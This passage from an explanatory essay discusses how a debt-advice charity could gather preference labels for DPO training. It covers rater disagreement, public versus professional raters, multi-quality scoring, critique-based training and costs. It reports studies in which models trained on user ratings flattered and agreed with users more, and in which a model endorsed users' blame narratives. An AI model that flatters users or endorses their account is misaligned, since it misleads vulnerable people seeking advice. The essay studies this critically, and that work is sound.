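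The charity would also lose many vague enquiries, since requests that could be read in several ways caused about a fifth of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues studied. A debt adviser should reply to such enquiries with a question. Generated labels might not make up for the loss, because an LLM judge scored answers to unclear requests an average of 8.48 out of 10 when they covered several readings, but only 6.94 when they asked for clarification.

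When the advisers disagree about which answer is better, they could write a third. If one wants to warn a client about court and another wants to reassure her first, both may accept a reply with a sentence of reassurance and a sentence of warning. If they still can't agree, they should leave the pair out of DPO training but keep the enquiry for testing.

### What users like and what a profession requires

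Raters can prefer the wrong answer even when they all agree. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train the same 13-billion-parameter model on each of 14 preference datasets. Two came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where volunteers compare chatbots. Training on these made the model better at following instructions but cut its safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 data and to 58.1 with the 2024 data. With the other human-labelled sets, the score stayed above 90. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers. They may also have disliked refusals.

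The harm can be much less obvious than toxicity. In PRISM-X, the models trained on people's ratings flattered and agreed with users more, and acted more like friends. Participants favoured both behaviours, even after the researchers accounted for response length, though they favoured specific, concrete content more. A person in debt might well like an answer that puts all the blame on the bank, and then ignore the bank's letters.

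*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of agreement in nearly 9,000 replies from GPT-5.6 to people who were venting or asking for advice on Reddit. It distinguished comforting someone from endorsing their account of who was to blame. Prompts to act as a close friend or a therapist both produced more comfort, but the friend prompt increased endorsement and the therapist prompt reduced it. Ordinary raters found the two styles similarly helpful. By majority vote, they noticed only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified. The study covered only first replies and did not measure whether endorsement harmed anyone.

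Ratings from members of the public, such as those in LLUMI's last stage, may therefore miss faults that a professional would notice. General reward models can miss them too. Three leading reward models agreed with 58%, 69% and 87% of the labels on PsyCoPref's test pairs, which GPT-4o had labelled using seven counselling principles. A model trained on PsyCoPref agreed with 98%, but this score partly reflects how well the model learned to imitate GPT-4o.

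Users also differ in which professional rules they accept. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) reports a study in urban India that compared two chatbots, including one called Verity that refused to prescribe medicine. Participants with more education chose Verity 64% of the time, compared with 28% for those with less. Several participants felt that a consultation without a prescription had little value. If a developer gave each group the chatbot it preferred, the less educated group would get the one that prescribed medicine.

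The charity in the example should therefore ask its clients and its advisers different questions. Clients can judge whether a reply is clear and whether they felt respected. Advisers should decide which replies are acceptable, and the charity can then choose the acceptable reply that clients like best.

### Rating each quality separately

Scoring answers on several qualities recovers some of the reasons behind a choice. In the 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues, the best results came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models scored answers separately on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Training on pairs chosen by the average of these scores gave an overall result only slightly better than training on pairs chosen by a single overall score (61.0 against 60.3).

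Averaging also loses much of the information in the separate scores. Suppose one reply to a person at risk scores 5 for warmth, 5 for clarity and 2 for safety, while another scores 3, 3 and 5. The unsafe reply has the higher average, 4.0 to 3.7. Zhang, Eack and Chen averaged their seven principles this way, but acknowledge that the weights should ideally depend on the case. The charity could instead reject any reply that scores below 4 for safety before comparing the other scores.

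Adding rating scales does not always add information. The psychiatrists in Jafari's study scored the severity and likelihood of any harm separately, but the two scores were almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.914. Scoring three or four qualities that the advisers can tell apart would be more useful than scoring eight.

### Written reasons and rubrics

An adviser who writes "this moralises about the takeaways" has identified the fault directly. DPO has no place for that sentence, so the charity would need another way to use it. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, turned written criticism into a training signal:

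1. The model answers a request from PRISM, using a small set of added weights for one persona, such as "concise".
2. A larger model compares the answer with a description of that persona and writes what to change and what to keep. If nothing needs changing, training skips the answer.
3. A frozen copy of the original model receives the description and the criticism, and calculates how probable each next token in the answer should be.
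4. Training moves the added weights towards those probabilities, so that the model behaves this way without seeing the criticism.

A preference label applies to a whole answer, while this method can correct individual words. The resulting system won 59.6% of comparisons against one trained only on the persona descriptions, as scored by an LLM judge and counting each tie as half a win.

The method needs new criticism for new answers throughout training, and a model generated all of it. Human advisers could not write it fast enough, but they could write reasons for a few hundred pairs and use them to instruct the model or to check whether its criticisms match their reasons.

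Reasons that come up repeatedly can also go into a rubric, a written list of what a good answer must do. A rubric makes labels more consistent when raters have misunderstood the task, but the psychiatrists in Jafari's study had detailed rubrics and still disagreed about values. A charity, unlike a research study, can settle such a disagreement by making a decision, for example on whether its chatbot must state that it is an AI. The rubric then records the charity's policy, even if some advisers would have chosen differently.

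### Separate models for separate groups

If disagreement comes from taste, a team could train a different model for each group or person. Kirk and colleagues tested this with the people whose preferences they had used. They trained a pooled model on everyone's ratings and a personal model that also learned a short code for each participant. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the original and the personal model 5.8 points above it. Most of the benefit came from the pooled data, although the personal model kept more of its advantage over the original than the pooled model did after adjusting for response length.

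Shen and colleagues instead used shared personas, which avoided separate training for each user. They trained warm, impersonal, concise and thorough versions, and a small classifier picked one or combined two for each request. The judge preferred the resulting answers to those produced by describing the same personas in a prompt, by 61.7% to 38.3%. When a request called for two personas, the classifier picked the right ones in 222 of 247 cases.

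Real users would be harder to satisfy. Shen and colleagues rewrote each test request to reveal the preference, as in "keep it friendly and short, please", and used a language model to judge the results. PRISM-X used GPT-4o to predict, from participants' actual conversations, which of four models each person had liked best. Its predictions were right 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

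Splitting a small set also leaves little data for each group. With four equal groups, the invented charity would have only 750 pairs for each, and some groups might have none about bailiffs. The charity could instead train one model on the whole set and let clients choose between short and detailed replies, with a separate instruction to the model for each. Participants in PRISM-X found it more acceptable to ask people for their preferences than to infer them, rating the two approaches 74 and 52 out of 100.

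### What a set of 3,000 pairs can afford

These additions would come on top of the $3,000 for the charity's basic comparisons, at the same hourly rate and with some invented timings:

| Addition | What it recovers | Time | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marking every choice as slight or clear | Strength | 4 hours | $125 |
| Four quality scores for both answers in 500 pairs | Some of the reasons | 17 hours | $500 |
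| Two more advisers on 300 pairs | How often advisers disagree | 20 hours | $600 |
| One sentence of explanation for every pair | Most of the reasons | 50 hours | $1,500 |
| 1,000 new comparisons for one group of users | That group's preferences | 33 hours | $1,000 |

Marking the strength of each choice costs little enough to do for every pair. Extra advisers are most valuable on self-harm and other serious cases, where they should judge every pair rather than a sample. The charity could ask for written explanations only when advisers disagree or when a reward model scores the rejected answer higher, and this would cost far less than $1,500. It should pay for separate comparisons by client group only if the groups turn out to want different things that an instruction can't provide.
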